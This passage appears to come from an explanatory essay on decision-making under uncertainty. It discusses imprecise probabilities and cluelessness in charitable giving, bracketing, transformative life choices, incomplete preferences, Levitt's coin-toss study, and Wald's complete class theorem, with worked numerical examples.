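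She could instead keep the whole range. Philosophers call this imprecise probability and represent it by a set of probability assignments, here one for each value of p from 0.4 to 0.6. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) give two reasons to use a set. Any single figure would be arbitrary, and a set can reflect weak evidence better because it can include every assignment compatible with that evidence. They admit that "compatible" is hard to define. With Ellsberg's urn, the number of balls fixes the lowest and highest possible chance of black, but the donor has to set her limits of 0.4 and 0.6 by judgement.

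The donor also needs a rule for choosing with a set of probabilities. One such rule, maximality, lets her choose any option unless another is at least as good for every probability in the set and better for at least one. A is worse than B at 0.4 and better at 0.6, so she may choose either. This does not mean that the gifts are equally good, because a small improvement to one of two equally good gifts would make it the better choice. If A's near-term advantage rose from 10 to 20, its expected advantage would range from −180 to +220, and she could still choose either.

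A rule slightly stricter than maximality permits only options that are best for at least one probability in the set. Suppose the donor can also split her money equally between the gifts, losing 2 units to fees. The split's expected advantage over B ranges from −97 to +103. For any value of p, either A or B is better than the split, so the stricter rule excludes it. Maximality permits it, because neither A nor B is better than the split for every value of p. If an option had to be best for every probability in the set, the donor would have no permissible choice.

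Maxmin expected utility, the cautious rule from the water example, gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on more than the difference in value between the gifts. If only A affects the long run, B is worth 0 and A is worth between −190 and +210, so the donor chooses B. If only B affects the long run, A is worth 10 and B is worth between −200 and +200, so she chooses A. The difference in value has the same range in both cases, but the rule selects whichever gift has no long-run effects, whether or not that gift does more good now.

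The cautious rule, maximality and the stricter rule all agree with expected utility if the range narrows to a single probability. All three also select A if the donor can raise the bottom of the range from 0.4 to 0.5.

### Ignoring the long run as a way of deciding

Thorstad and Mogensen think that rules for sets of probabilities give clueless people too little guidance. When the set is very wide, almost any option is best under some probability in it, so a rule that permits all such options would allow someone to spend the day poisoning pigeons in the park instead of going to work. Rules that use only the lowest and highest expected utilities avoid this problem, but they make everyday choices depend on the most extreme futures anyone can imagine.

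Cluelessness creates two problems for anyone who thinks that most of an act's expected value lies in its long-run effects. The first, which Thorstad and Mogensen call decision paralysis, is that she cannot tell what she should do. The second, which they call demandingness, is that even trying to find out would take far too much time. Modelling the long-run effects of getting up early, for example, would take years.

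Collecting more evidence before acting would take even longer and would not end the donor's paralysis, since she is also clueless about the long-run effects of collecting evidence. Another proposal is to treat very small probabilities as zero, but people cannot tell which distant effects are improbable enough to ignore.

Thorstad and Mogensen's answer is that people can know a good way to decide without knowing which option is best. They give three examples:

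- Someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models, including models of the long run.
- Someone with $500 should pass the decision to an organisation with more resources or, if she can't, compare a few options using rough models.
- Someone deciding whether to get out of bed should think only about the near future.

How much effort a donor puts into research should depend on the stakes, because research takes about the same effort whatever the size of the gift. Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.5, and research is equally likely to lower it to 0.45 or raise it to 0.55. Without research she chooses A, which has an expected advantage over B of 10. With research she chooses A if the probability rises, for an advantage over B of 110, and B if it falls, for an advantage of 0. The average is 55, so the research is worth 45 units. If both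 gifts were a hundredth of the size, it would be worth only 0.45 units.

Thorstad and Mogensen also use the argument about bias and variance from the savings example. A model of the distant future needs many uncertain inputs, such as the speed of space travel and the density of nearby planets. Each input is another possible source of error, and nobody can test the model's predictions. A simple rule that ignores the long run avoids these errors.

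They do not think that a way of deciding is rational only if it leads to the right act. In one example, an investor called Frank buys shares because voices in his head tell him to. The shares happen to be the best choice given his evidence, but he has still decided irrationally. They conclude that a person may have good reason to use a procedure even when she cannot tell whether it has led her to the best option.

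*Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, a post on an effective altruism forum, objects that a rule may work well over short periods but not over very long ones. It adds that intuitions about which procedures work are unreliable when the results lie in the distant future. It also objects that the argument about variance is irrelevant if the real problem is that the model leaves out something important.

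The example with the two gifts supports this objection. Suppose a donor always chooses the gift that does 10 units more good in the near term. If her choices also turn out better in the long run half the time, they are 10 units better than the alternatives on average. If they turn out better only 49% of the time, they are 10 units worse. An observer would need the long-run results of about 10,000 gifts to tell these two cases apart reliably, so a good record over a few years is almost no evidence of which one is true.

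Thorstad and Mogensen accept that nobody has observed the long-run effects of such choices. Simple rules are therefore as untested as complicated models. The argument about variance gives a reason to distrust an elaborate model, but little reason to think a simple rule does well. The argument about effort is stronger. If a donor has no reason to expect better results from a complicated method, she can reasonably use one that takes less effort.

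### Setting aside effects that nobody can compare

Kollin and colleagues propose ignoring some long-run effects for a different reason. They start from the common-sense idea that a person should decide by the consequences about which she is not clueless. They call this bracketing, which differs from the choice bracketing of shoppers and investors who treat linked decisions separately. They intend it as a standard for what to choose, not just a way to save effort.

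To use this strategy, the donor considers who gains and who loses. For people alive now, A is better than B by 10 units, whatever p is. For people in the future, A's expected advantage ranges from −200 to +200, so she cannot say which gift is better for them. She sets the future people aside and chooses A.

Kollin and colleagues describe two versions of the method. In bottom-up bracketing, the donor considers each beneficiary separately, sets aside those for whom the comparison is unclear, and adds up the effects on the rest. In top-down bracketing, she looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the combined comparison is clear. She prefers one gift to another if it is at least as good for all of these groups and better for at least one.

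The bottom-up and top-down versions can lead to different choices. Suppose gift C gives 1 unit to a child and 10 units to either the north or the south of a country, depending on an event. The donor knows nothing about the event's probability. Gift D gives nothing to the child but 20 units to whichever region C misses. D does more good whatever happens, by 20 units to 11, but for each region alone it is unclear which gift is better. Someone using the bottom-up version therefore ignores both regions and chooses C for the sake of the child. With the top-down version, the donor compares the gifts for the child and both regions together, sees that D is better, and chooses it. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason.

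Top-down bracketing also agrees with expected utility when the probabilities are known. If the donor knew that p was 0.45, A would be 90 units worse than B for everyone combined, so she would have nothing to set aside and would choose B. When p could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, she makes the same choice as someone who is certain that p is 0.5, even though her evidence does not single out that figure.

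The philosopher Brian Hedden has objected to similar principles. He argues that when it is unclear which option is better for someone, the reasons on each side do not balance exactly, so a small reason elsewhere need not settle the matter. In the donor's case, 10 units for people alive now might not be enough to decide between gifts whose effects on the future could differ by an expected 200 units in either direction. Kollin and colleagues reply that this assumes unclear effects still count, which they deny. That answers the objection, but their argument in favour of bracketing is that it gives a sensible answer in cases such as the bed nets, and this will not persuade someone who thinks the donor has no reason to prefer A.

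The result can also depend on how the donor divides the beneficiaries. If she treated the whole world as one beneficiary, she could not set anything aside and would get no answer. Kollin and colleagues suggest dividing the world into regions of space and time, partly because her choice can affect which people will exist.

Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing favours gifts that help people soon, because people usually know more about the near future than the distant future. This challenges longtermism, roughly the view that effects on the far future matter most. Longtermists reply that some outcomes, such as human extinction, are clearly bad. But a donor can know this and still be unsure whether her gift makes extinction less likely. For example, research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a biological weapon.

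### Losing value over a series of choices

A series of choices that each seem reasonable can lead to a loss. Suppose the donor has arranged to give gift A and uses maximality. She may switch to B, since both gifts are permissible. If someone then offers her a version of A that does 1 unit less good, she may accept that too, because neither it nor B is better for every value of p. She ends up doing 1 unit less good than if she had kept A.

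The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz has developed a way to avoid this, which he calls wise choice. The donor judges whole plans and rejects any that she would have a reason to abandon along the way. The plan to switch to B and then to the worse version of A fails this test because keeping A would have a better result.

Another problem with bracketing is that it can produce circular rankings. The table adapts an example from Kollin and colleagues. The future person's benefit depends on an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

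| Gift | Benefit to a person alive now | Benefit to a future person if the event happens | Benefit to a future person if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The donor cannot tell whether X or Y is better for the future person, so she sets that person aside and prefers X to Y. For the same reason, she prefers Y to Z. But Z is better than X for the future person whether or not the event happens, and the future person gains more than the present person loses, so the donor prefers Z to X.

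Suppose she starts with X and can exchange it for a slightly worse version of X. If she refuses, she will be offered Y, and if she refuses that, Z. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take Z. The offer of Y is therefore a choice between Y and Z, and she would take Y. That makes the first offer a choice between the worse version of X and Y. She accepts the worse version of X because it is better than Y for the person alive now, but she could have kept the original X by refusing every offer.

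Kollin and colleagues reply that she should apply wise choice before bracketing. Applying wise choice means counting the effects on everyone and rejecting any plan that is clearly worse than another acceptable plan still open to her. Z is clearly better than both versions of X, so she rejects every plan that ends with either version. The remaining plans end with Y or Z, and bracketing then leads her to choose Y.

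This prevents her from accepting a gift clearly worse than one she could have had. But she now ends up with Y, although bracketing ranks the worse version of X above Y when she compares only those two. Kollin and colleagues accept this because they think clear comparisons should come first. They are not confident they have found the best way to extend bracketing to a series of choices. Their version may not recommend gathering information that would make an unclear comparison clear, even when this seems necessary.

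### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

The donor in these examples knows what could happen, if not how likely it is. Real donors, like Savage's cook, may also fail to think of some outcomes. A line for "something else" needs a probability as well as a utility, and there is no obvious way to choose that probability. Kollin and colleagues take this as a reason to use a very wide set of probabilities. This makes more comparisons unclear, so a donor who uses bracketing has to set more effects aside.

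In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, the economist Peter Hammond (2025) starts from how such lists grow. He uses decision trees, diagrams in which each choice or event leads to further branches, and illustrates the idea with Homer's story of Odysseus and the Sirens.

A naive sailor's decision tree has two branches: he can sail near the Sirens' island and get home early, or avoid it and get home late. The sorceress Circe tells Odysseus that sailors who hear the Sirens sing stay on the island and die, which adds a branch he had not considered. She then adds two more by suggesting that he block his crew's ears with wax, and that his men tie him to the mast with his own ears open so he can hear the song and survive. Odysseus could not have discovered these possibilities by revising the probabilities in the naive sailor's tree, because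 the tree did not include them.

Hammond's decision trees can grow in ways that nobody could have listed in advance, whereas many theories of unawareness assume that a complete list of possibilities exists, even if the decision-maker knows only part of it. To decide, a person cuts the tree short and estimates the value of reaching each point where she cut it. Hammond thinks Simon's idea of satisficing applies to this stage, so a person should stop adding detail once the tree is good enough and then look for the best option within it.

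She can also allow for events she has not imagined. If v is the value of a branch when everything goes as foreseen, h is the probability of something unforeseen, and w is her estimate of what the branch would then be worth, its value is

(1 − h)v + hw.

Suppose the donor expects A to be 10 units better than B if nothing unforeseen happens, and puts the chance of something unforeseen at 20%. If she thinks A would be 30 units worse than B in that case, its expected advantage is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so she should choose A. If she thinks it would be 60 units worse, its expected advantage is −4, so she should choose B.

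Hammond shows that a person can still maximise expected utility in such a shortened tree. But she has to supply h and w herself, and he acknowledges that nothing in the theory ensures that such estimates are justified. Even strong chess players miss possibilities. Vladimir Kramnik once planned his moves against the program Deep Fritz without noticing that it could checkmate him with its queen. Chess programs can improve their estimates by playing out many random games from a position and averaging the results, because they have the rules and can determine who wins. A donor has no such rules for the next thousand years, so she has little to guide her choice between −30 and −60.

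## Changing your life when you cannot yet value the outcome

The donor could not foresee most of what her gift would do. Someone deciding whether to have a child or change career can often foresee a good deal, such as the hours and money involved, but may still be unable to tell how good the new life would be for them.

Suppose a graduate is choosing between law and philosophy. A standard method, multi-attribute utility, is to list what matters about a career, score each option on each point, weight the scores by importance, and add them up.

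| | Weight | Law | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.4 | 90 | 40 |
| Interest of the work | 0.4 | 50 | 90 |
| Free time | 0.2 | 30 | 60 |
| Weighted total | | 62 | 64 |

If she were sure to succeed at either, she should choose philosophy. But suppose she has an 80% chance of succeeding as a lawyer and a 50% chance as a philosopher, and that failing at either has a utility of 20. Law then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 62 + 0.2 × 20 = 53.6, and philosophy has 42, so she should go to law school.

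To use the table, she needs both scores and weights. She may not have the scores, because she has never lived either life. She may also lack the weights, because she has not settled how much pay she would give up for more interesting work.

### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

In *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting* (2015), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot assign a value to having a first child. She counts a choice as rational even if its values and probabilities are only roughly correct. She criticises a familiar way of deciding, in which a couple imagine what being parents would be like, compare it with staying childless, and choose whichever seems better.

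Paul's argument uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, knows all the science of colour but not what it is like to see red. Paul adds that Mary cannot know whether red will delight or frighten her, so she cannot put a value on seeing it. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, because a person can learn what it is like only by having it. She thinks having a first child is such an experience, since nothing earlier in a person's life is similar enough to judge by. A couple who stay childless because they imagine disliking parenthood therefore make the same mistake as a couple who have a child because they imagine loving it.

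An experience can also be personally transformative, meaning it changes what someone cares about. The direction of the change may be hard to predict. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) gives the example of war, which leaves some people kinder and others more callous.

Suppose a woman now rates life without children at 70 and life as a parent at 50. If she had a child, her values would change, and she would rate life as a parent at 90 and life without children at 30. Whichever she chooses, she will later think she chose well, so she cannot use her future approval to decide.

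Mary's ignorance may be more complete than a prospective parent's. Someone who has never broken a leg does not know what it feels like, but she knows enough to avoid it. Paul asks only for rough values, so her argument requires that people not know even roughly how good parenthood would be for them, in addition to not knowing how it would feel. The Templeton Foundation describes a project in which Paul and her collaborator Xie survey expecting parents before and after the birth, to see whether they feel they have learned something they could not have learned otherwise. Parents could feel this even if they had guessed roughly how good parenthood would be for them.

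### Adding one's future values to the calculation

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied that expected utility theory can handle this kind of ignorance like any other. A woman who does not know how she would value parenthood can list the utilities it might have for her and give each a probability based on what similar parents report. If 60% of them rate their lives at 90 and 40% at 30, parenthood has an expected utility of 66, so she should stay childless if she rates that life at 70. If 70% rate their lives at 90 and the rest at 30, the expected utility rises to 72 and she should have a child.

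The woman in the earlier example still has to decide which of her values count. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposed valuing each possible life by a weighted average of the utilities that a person's past, present and future selves would give it. If we ignore her past self, she would rate a childless life at 70 both now and later, and parenthood at 50 now and 90 later. With equal weights the two lives tie at 70, and if she gives her future self any more weight, she should have the child. This assumes that her 50 and her 90 are on the same scale, although they come from different sets of values. Checking that may be as hard as comparing how happy two people are.

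Paul answered that someone who decides this way relies on statistics about other people, which may not fit her. She would also have to set aside her own view of her future and have a child if the figures favoured it, however little she wanted one. Paul also doubts that the reports of people who have changed can settle the matter. In her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines that everyone who has become a vampire recommends it, but they judge it by a vampire's values.

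If the statistics fit the woman poorly, she can still use Pettigrew's method with probabilities that reflect her doubts about them. The objection about her own view is harder to answer. On this objection, she should not run her life by the calculation, even though she could do it.

### When neither career is better

A person may know two careers well and still be unable to rank them. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022) discusses what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices, in which someone prefers each option in some respects but has no settled way of weighing those respects against each other.

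Chang's best-known example is the choice between law and philosophy. Suppose the graduate prefers neither career, then learns that the law job pays slightly more than she thought. If she still prefers neither, the two careers were not equally good, because the extra money would have broken a tie, as with the donor's two gifts. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

The table shows how this can happen. Suppose the graduate is sure that free time has a weight of 0.2, but can only say that the weight of pay is between 0.3 and 0.5, with the rest going to the interest of the work. Law then scores between 11 points worse than philosophy and 7 points better. If a rise lifts law's score for pay from 90 to 92, the range becomes 10.4 points worse to 8 points better, so the graduate still cannot tell which option is better.

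The argument does not rule out that one career is better and she has failed to find out which, because a small rise would not settle that doubt. The argument is more convincing when she keeps learning about both careers and still hesitates. Her preferences then violate the completeness axiom. Doody points out in *Hard Choices Made Harder* that theorists have often assumed this axiom for mathematical convenience.

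### Discovery, small steps and commitment

Paul's own proposal is that a woman deciding whether to become a parent can ask whether she wants to discover what it is like and who she would become, rather than whether she would enjoy it. She can answer this without knowing how the discovery will turn out. But she cannot entirely ignore how it will turn out, since few people would accept a terrible life to find out what it was like. If she did know the utilities, her wish for discovery would be one more thing to include in the calculation.

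In a 2006 essay, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit defined a "big decision" as one that changes who a person is and cannot be undone. The person makes it knowingly and keeps thinking about the life she rejected. Ullmann-Margalit doubted that ordinary standards of rationality apply to such decisions, because the person's values may change as a result. She also observed that people often drift into a new life through a series of small steps, and only later see that these amounted to a big decision.

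Small steps can be a sensible strategy if the person can turn back, which she can't do after having a child. Someone who teaches one evening a week while keeping her job learns whether she likes teaching, much as the property developer learned about a new estate agent by trying one for a month. If she likes teaching more than she expected, she can correct her table.

Chang's strategy is for people whose existing reasons do not settle a choice. She thinks two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal either. A person facing such options can commit to one, and Chang holds that the commitment gives her a new reason to pursue it. The graduate who commits to philosophy makes herself someone for whom philosophy is the better career.

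For Chang, commitments create reasons only when the existing reasons do not settle the choice. People therefore cannot justify a plainly worse option by committing to it, and her strategy agrees with expected utility when one option in the table is clearly best.

Commitment can also prevent a series of choices from leaving someone worse off. Without it, a graduate could leave philosophy for law and then return to a worse philosophy job, much as the donor could end up with a worse version of her first gift. If she has committed to philosophy, she has a reason to refuse the first switch. Others think people can avoid such losses without resolving their preferences. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley uses a puzzle about two holidays to argue that someone with incomplete preferences can still be rational over a series of choices.

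### Two boxes and twenty dollars

Incomplete preferences cause further trouble when chance is involved. *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) introduced a puzzle now known as opaque sweetening, which Doody presents with two closed boxes, one larger than the other. A coin toss has decided which box holds a voucher for a skiing holiday and which holds one for a beach holiday. The chooser does not prefer either holiday to the other, and adding $20 to one would not change that. Someone then puts $20 in the larger box.

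| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | Skiing + $20 | Beach + $20 |
| Regular box | Beach | Skiing |

One plausible rule is to compare the possible prizes in each box and how likely each prize is. Both boxes give an even chance of each holiday, and the larger one adds $20 either way, so under this rule the chooser must take the larger box.

Another plausible rule is to compare the boxes under each result of the toss. If the coin landed heads, she does not prefer skiing plus $20 to the beach. If it landed tails, she does not prefer the beach plus $20 to skiing. So she knows that she does not prefer what is in the larger box to what is in the regular box, and under this rule she may take either.

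Doody shows how the rules conflict by comparing both boxes with the larger box as it was before anyone added the $20. The larger box then offered the same prizes as the regular box with the same chances, so by the first rule the chooser should be indifferent between them. The $20 improves the larger box whichever way the coin landed, so if the two were equally good before, the larger box must now be better. Defenders of the second rule deny that she should have been indifferent, and say she should be as undecided between the boxes as she is between the holidays inside them.

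Hare cautiously favours taking the $20. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also defends comparing the chances of each prize, even when some prizes are incomparable. Doody considers both rules contentious, because the main reason to accept either is a reason to reject the other.

There is a good case for the larger box. Suppose the chooser decides that skiing is worth 60 and the beach 40, and that $20 adds 1. The larger box then has an expected utility of 51 and the regular box 50. If she decides on 40 and 60 instead, the figures are the same. Expected utility favours the larger box however she settles her values, as long as the money adds the same amount to each holiday. This resembles maximality, except that the unsettled figures are utilities instead of probabilities. The second rule also allows her to take the larger box, so taking it breaks neither rule. Whether it would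 be irrational to leave the $20 behind remains in dispute.

### Leaving a major decision to a coin

Some people who cannot decide are willing to let a coin toss decide for them. In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt (2020) describes a website he set up in January 2013 for people struggling with a decision. He recruited them mostly through social media connected with his Freakonomics books and podcast. Visitors picked a question, such as whether to quit their job, and the site tossed a virtual coin. Heads meant they should make the change within two months, and tails meant they should hold off for at least two months. In about a year the site recorded 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 415 about having a child.

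Levitt surveyed participants after two months and again after six. At two months, 63% of those who replied had followed the coin toss, compared with the 50% expected if the coin had no influence. For questions that outside raters considered important, the figure was 56%.

People who make changes differ in many ways from people who do not, so Levitt compared those who got heads with those who got tails. For important decisions, the heads group was about 0.24 points happier after six months on a ten-point scale. Getting heads made people only 11.2 percentage points more likely to make a change, so if the whole difference came from people the coin swayed, changing made them 0.24/0.112, or about 2.15 points, happier. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 3.4. At two months the estimated gain was only 0.55 points and could easily have been due to chance.

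The estimates for single questions are much less precise. Quitting a job and ending a relationship both had significant estimated gains after six months. The estimated effect of having a child was a loss of 0.45 points, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 3 to a gain of 2. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about whether to have a child, the decision that Paul discusses.

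The participants also tended to be unusually young, male and highly educated, and many were fans of Levitt's work who may have wanted to please him. Only 8,159 completed the six-month survey. People who had followed the coin were more likely to reply, which Levitt estimates could account for 25% to 30% of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions at six months. He found no sign that happy people replied more often after heads than after tails, a pattern that would have biased the happiness result more seriously.

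Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. He considers his result inconsistent with expected utility theory, because people whom a coin can sway should be nearly indifferent and so, on average, equally well off either way. This assumes they care only about happiness. Someone who stays in a relationship partly out of loyalty might not be wrong to stay, even if leaving would make them happier. A person who finds the two lives incomparable may also follow a coin, and the small-improvement argument shows that finding them incomparable is different from rating them as equal.

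### Weighted tables and first thoughts

*Successful everyday decision making* (Banks and Gamblin, 2022) tested whether something like the graduate's table predicts how satisfied people are with their choices. In three online experiments, participants described a decision they were facing and its two options. Some listed up to six attributes, then rated, for each option, how good or bad each attribute was and how likely it was. The researchers weighted the good-or-bad ratings by likelihood, not importance, and added them up. Other participants wrote down the first thoughts or images that each option brought to mind and rated those, and the researchers summed these ratings too.

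In the third experiment, participants used both methods and reported a week later how the decision had turned out. The table shows how much of the variation in their answers each score explained.

| Score | Satisfaction after a week | Success after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-attribute utility | 8.4% | 6.7% |
| Attribute ratings without likelihoods | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| Free associations | 15.0% | 17.0% |
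| Multi-attribute utility and free associations | 21.8% | 23.5% |

Leaving out the likelihoods made little difference, just as savers often did as well with equal shares as with calculated ones. Free associations predicted the outcome better than multi-attribute utility did, and the two together predicted it best. When participants first made their choices, however, multi-attribute utility had been the better predictor of satisfaction, at 14.7% against 8.4% for free associations.

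Nobody had to follow either score, so the experiment does not show that people would choose better by trusting their first thoughts. Participants also judged their own success after a week, which is long enough to judge a meal but not a move to another city. Food and drink was the most common topic, at 26% of decisions across the three experiments, partly because the instructions used it as an example.

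Banks and Gamblin suggest that free associations are useful because they draw on experience. Participants were more satisfied with the kinds of decisions they made often and knew a lot about. If free associations are reliable because of experience, they should be least reliable for a decision like whether to have a first child.

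## How the strategies in these cases relate to utility maximisation

In the seven cases, people lack different things, from knowledge of later offers to settled values. Their strategies can relate to maximising expected utility in four ways:

- A strategy may make the same choice under conditions that someone can state, as a reservation price does in a market that never changes.
- It may approximate the best choice with a guarantee.
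- It may maximise expected utility for a prior that its user never states.
- It may apply a different standard, which can conflict with expected utility.

| Case | What is missing | Strategy | What it does in the tidy case | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a house | Knowledge of later offers | Take the first offer that reaches an aspiration level | Maximises if the level equals the reservation price | Same choice under conditions |
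| Filling a basket | Time to compare all combinations | Buy by value per unit of cost, or take the best single item if it is worth more | Gets at least half the best value | Approximation with a guarantee |
| Dividing savings | Reliable estimates of returns | Equal shares | Maximises if the assets are alike | Hidden prior |
| Planning a water supply | Agreed probabilities | Minimax regret | Can pick a plan with lower expected utility | Different standard |
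| Playing a game | A belief about the opponent | Best reply to a random opponent (Level-1) | Maximises if the opponent does move at random | Hidden prior |
| Giving to charity | A single probability for long-run effects | Set aside people for whom the comparison is unclear | Maximises, because nothing is unclear | Different standard once the probability is missing |
| Changing your life | Settled values | Commit to one option | Maximises if one option is clearly best | Same choice under conditions |

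Some strategies fit more than one description. Minimax regret gives the water agency a kind of guarantee by limiting how much expected utility it can lose, but the agency's choice can then depend on which plans it rejected. How a strategy relates to utility maximisation can also depend on the problem. Buying by value per unit of cost always maximises utility if goods can be divided, but may not if they must be bought whole.

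How a strategy relates to utility maximisation determines what a person needs to check before relying on it. A house-seller should ask whether the market is stable, and a shopper whether half the best value is enough. A saver who splits her money equally among funds should ask whether she believes the funds are roughly alike. Someone who uses a standard other than utility maximisation has to defend that standard.

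### Whether every sensible strategy maximises something

A defender of expected utility could try to reduce the four relations to one by arguing that every sensible strategy maximises expected utility, even if it doesn't appear to. One way to do this is to adjust the utilities. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz points out that someone who values obeying orders, or keeping to her habits and plans, can maximise expected utility with little thought by doing so.

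Schwarz suggests a similar explanation for the bets on Ellsberg's urn. If people value known odds for their own sake, winning a bet with known odds is worth more to them than winning the same money on a bet with unknown odds. This preference could save effort, because people who know the odds don't have to work out how confident to be.

Take-the-best, which decides by a single cue, fits utility maximisation only if the mathematics is adjusted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2011 Arló-Costa and Pedersen represented such rules as maximising a non-standard kind of expectation that drops the continuity axiom. Without that axiom, an earlier cue can matter infinitely more than a later one.

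These explanations are informative only if there is independent evidence of the person's tastes, because any choice maximises some utility function if an observer may pick the function after seeing the choice. A stricter test is to hold the utilities fixed and check whether some prior would make the choice best.

### Wald's theorem with two states

The main result on this question is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) considered the class of all rules that are best for some prior. He proved that, under weak conditions, for any rule outside this class, there is a rule inside it that does at least as well in every state.

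Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, gives a sharper version for a finite number of states. A rule is undominated exactly when it is best for some prior that gives every state a positive probability. The rules compared include mixtures, which pick among the basic rules at random with fixed probabilities.

Suppose the water agency faces only a wet or a dry future, and engineers add a pipeline to its list. The other figures stay the same.

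| Plan | Wet future | Dry future |
|---|---|---|
| No expansion | 100 | −100 |
| Flexible expansion | 80 | 20 |
| Large dam | 30 | 70 |
| Pipeline | 50 | 40 |

No other plan on the list dominates the pipeline, since flexible expansion is worse in a dry future and the dam is worse in a wet one. But tossing a coin between those two would dominate it, because the agency would get 55 on average in a wet future and 45 in a dry one.

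The pipeline is also not the best plan under any prior. Flexible expansion has a higher expected utility than the pipeline whenever the chance of a dry future is below 60%, and the dam does whenever it is above 40%, so at least one of them is always better. If engineers improved the pipeline to 60 and 50, no mixture of the other plans would dominate it, and it would have the highest expected utility whenever the chance of a dry future was between 40% and 60%.

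A graph shows why the two tests agree. Each plan is a point, with its benefit in a wet future on the horizontal axis and its benefit in a dry future on the vertical axis. The mixtures fill in the lines between the points and the area they enclose, which gives a region with no dents. Points further up or to the right are better, so the undominated points lie along the upper right edge. The original pipeline lies inside the region, and the improved one forms a new corner on the edge.

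For any given prior, all points with the same expected utility lie on a straight line. If the two futures are equally likely, the line falls by one unit for each unit it moves to the right. The best plan for a given prior is the last point in the region that the line touches as it slides up and to the right. With the original four plans and equal odds, the line last touches the region along the whole edge between flexible expansion and the dam, so both plans and all their mixtures have the same expected utility, 50. A higher chance of a dry future makes the line flatter, and the last point it touches is then the dam, even if the agency is certain of a dry future.

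Because the region has no dents, every point on its upper right edge has a line that touches the region there without cutting through it. The line's slope gives a prior under which that point is best. The prior must give both futures a positive probability, because an agency certain of a wet future would be indifferent between no expansion and a plan worth 100 if wet and −150 if dry, even though no expansion dominates that plan.

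The theorem also covers rules that respond to evidence. Suppose the agency can get a forecast that is right 80% of the time in either future, and decides to build the dam if the forecast is dry and expand flexibly if it is wet. This rule yields 70 on average in a wet future and 60 in a dry one. It is the best way to use the forecast to choose among the original four plans if the chance of a dry future, before the forecast arrives, is between 40% and 80%.

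Even an extremely cautious choice can maximise expected utility under some prior. If the agency can randomise, it gets the best worst case by building the dam with probability 60% and expanding flexibly with probability 40%, which yields 50 on average in either future. This mixture is also among the best options for an agency that thinks the two futures equally likely. In *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, Kuzmics (2017) makes the general point that a person who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that violate expected utility theory but will always choose as if she were maximising expected utility.

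### Why the result may need a coin

This "as if" result depends on mixtures, and a variant of Ellsberg's problem shows what can happen without them. One urn holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and another holds 100 balls, each green or yellow, in an unknown proportion. A person can bet on white, green or yellow.

White wins with a probability of 49%. Under any prior about the second urn, either green or yellow has at least a 50% chance of winning, so white is never best. Yet neither green nor yellow dominates white, because either could have a lower chance of winning. Tossing a fair coin to choose between green and yellow does dominate white, because it wins half the time whatever the urn contains, as the decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961.

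But the person must also stick to the result of the toss. If the result is green, she again faces a bet with unknown odds, and someone who dislikes such bets may want to toss again or return to white.

Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested how people choose in this problem. Some participants could pick only a colour. Others could also choose a bet that the experimenters would settle by a coin toss, so they didn't have to hold themselves to the result. Some participants watched two short videos before choosing, one explaining Raiffa's argument and the other pointing out that nobody knows the odds of winning once the coin has landed.

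| Options | Chose white without videos | Chose white after both videos |
|---|---|---|
| Three colours | 45% | 58% |
| Three colours and the coin | 37% | 23% |

After both videos, 58% of those without the coin option chose white, a bet that is not best for any prior. The rise from 45% to 58% could be due to chance. The gap between 58% and the 23% who chose white when the coin was available is too large to be due to chance, although the researchers decided to test it only after seeing the data. The results suggest that many people do not want to act like expected utility maximisers when no single option dominates their choice. Some people also choose dominated options, as the 23% did.

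Random market prices can sometimes replace the coin. In *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022) study investors who can place limit orders, which are instructions to trade only at certain prices. Suppose an asset will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, and its price tomorrow is equally likely to be anything in between, whatever the asset is worth. An investor who dislikes unknown odds might refuse to trade at many of these prices.

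But suppose she can decide today to buy one unit if the price is below 50 and sell one if it is above. Half the time she buys, at an average price of 25, and half the time she sells, at an average price of 75. If the asset turns out to be worth v, her average profit is

½ × (v − 25) + ½ × (75 − v) = 25.

She expects to make 25 whether the asset turns out to be worthless or valuable, so this order dominates never trading. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove more generally that, when limit orders are available, investors who fit the standard models of aversion to unknown odds make only choices that are also best for some prior, so an observer cannot tell them from expected utility maximisers. The result depends on the investor placing her order before she learns the price.

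### Three limits of the theorem

The prior that would justify a choice may change with the list of options. When the proposal for a desalination plant made the water agency switch from flexible expansion to the dam, each choice was best for some prior. If wet and middle futures were equally likely, the first choice was best only if the chance of a dry future was at most 37.5%, and the second only if it was at least 37.5%. An expected utility maximiser would have kept the same prior, but Wald's theorem does not require this because it applies to one list at a time.

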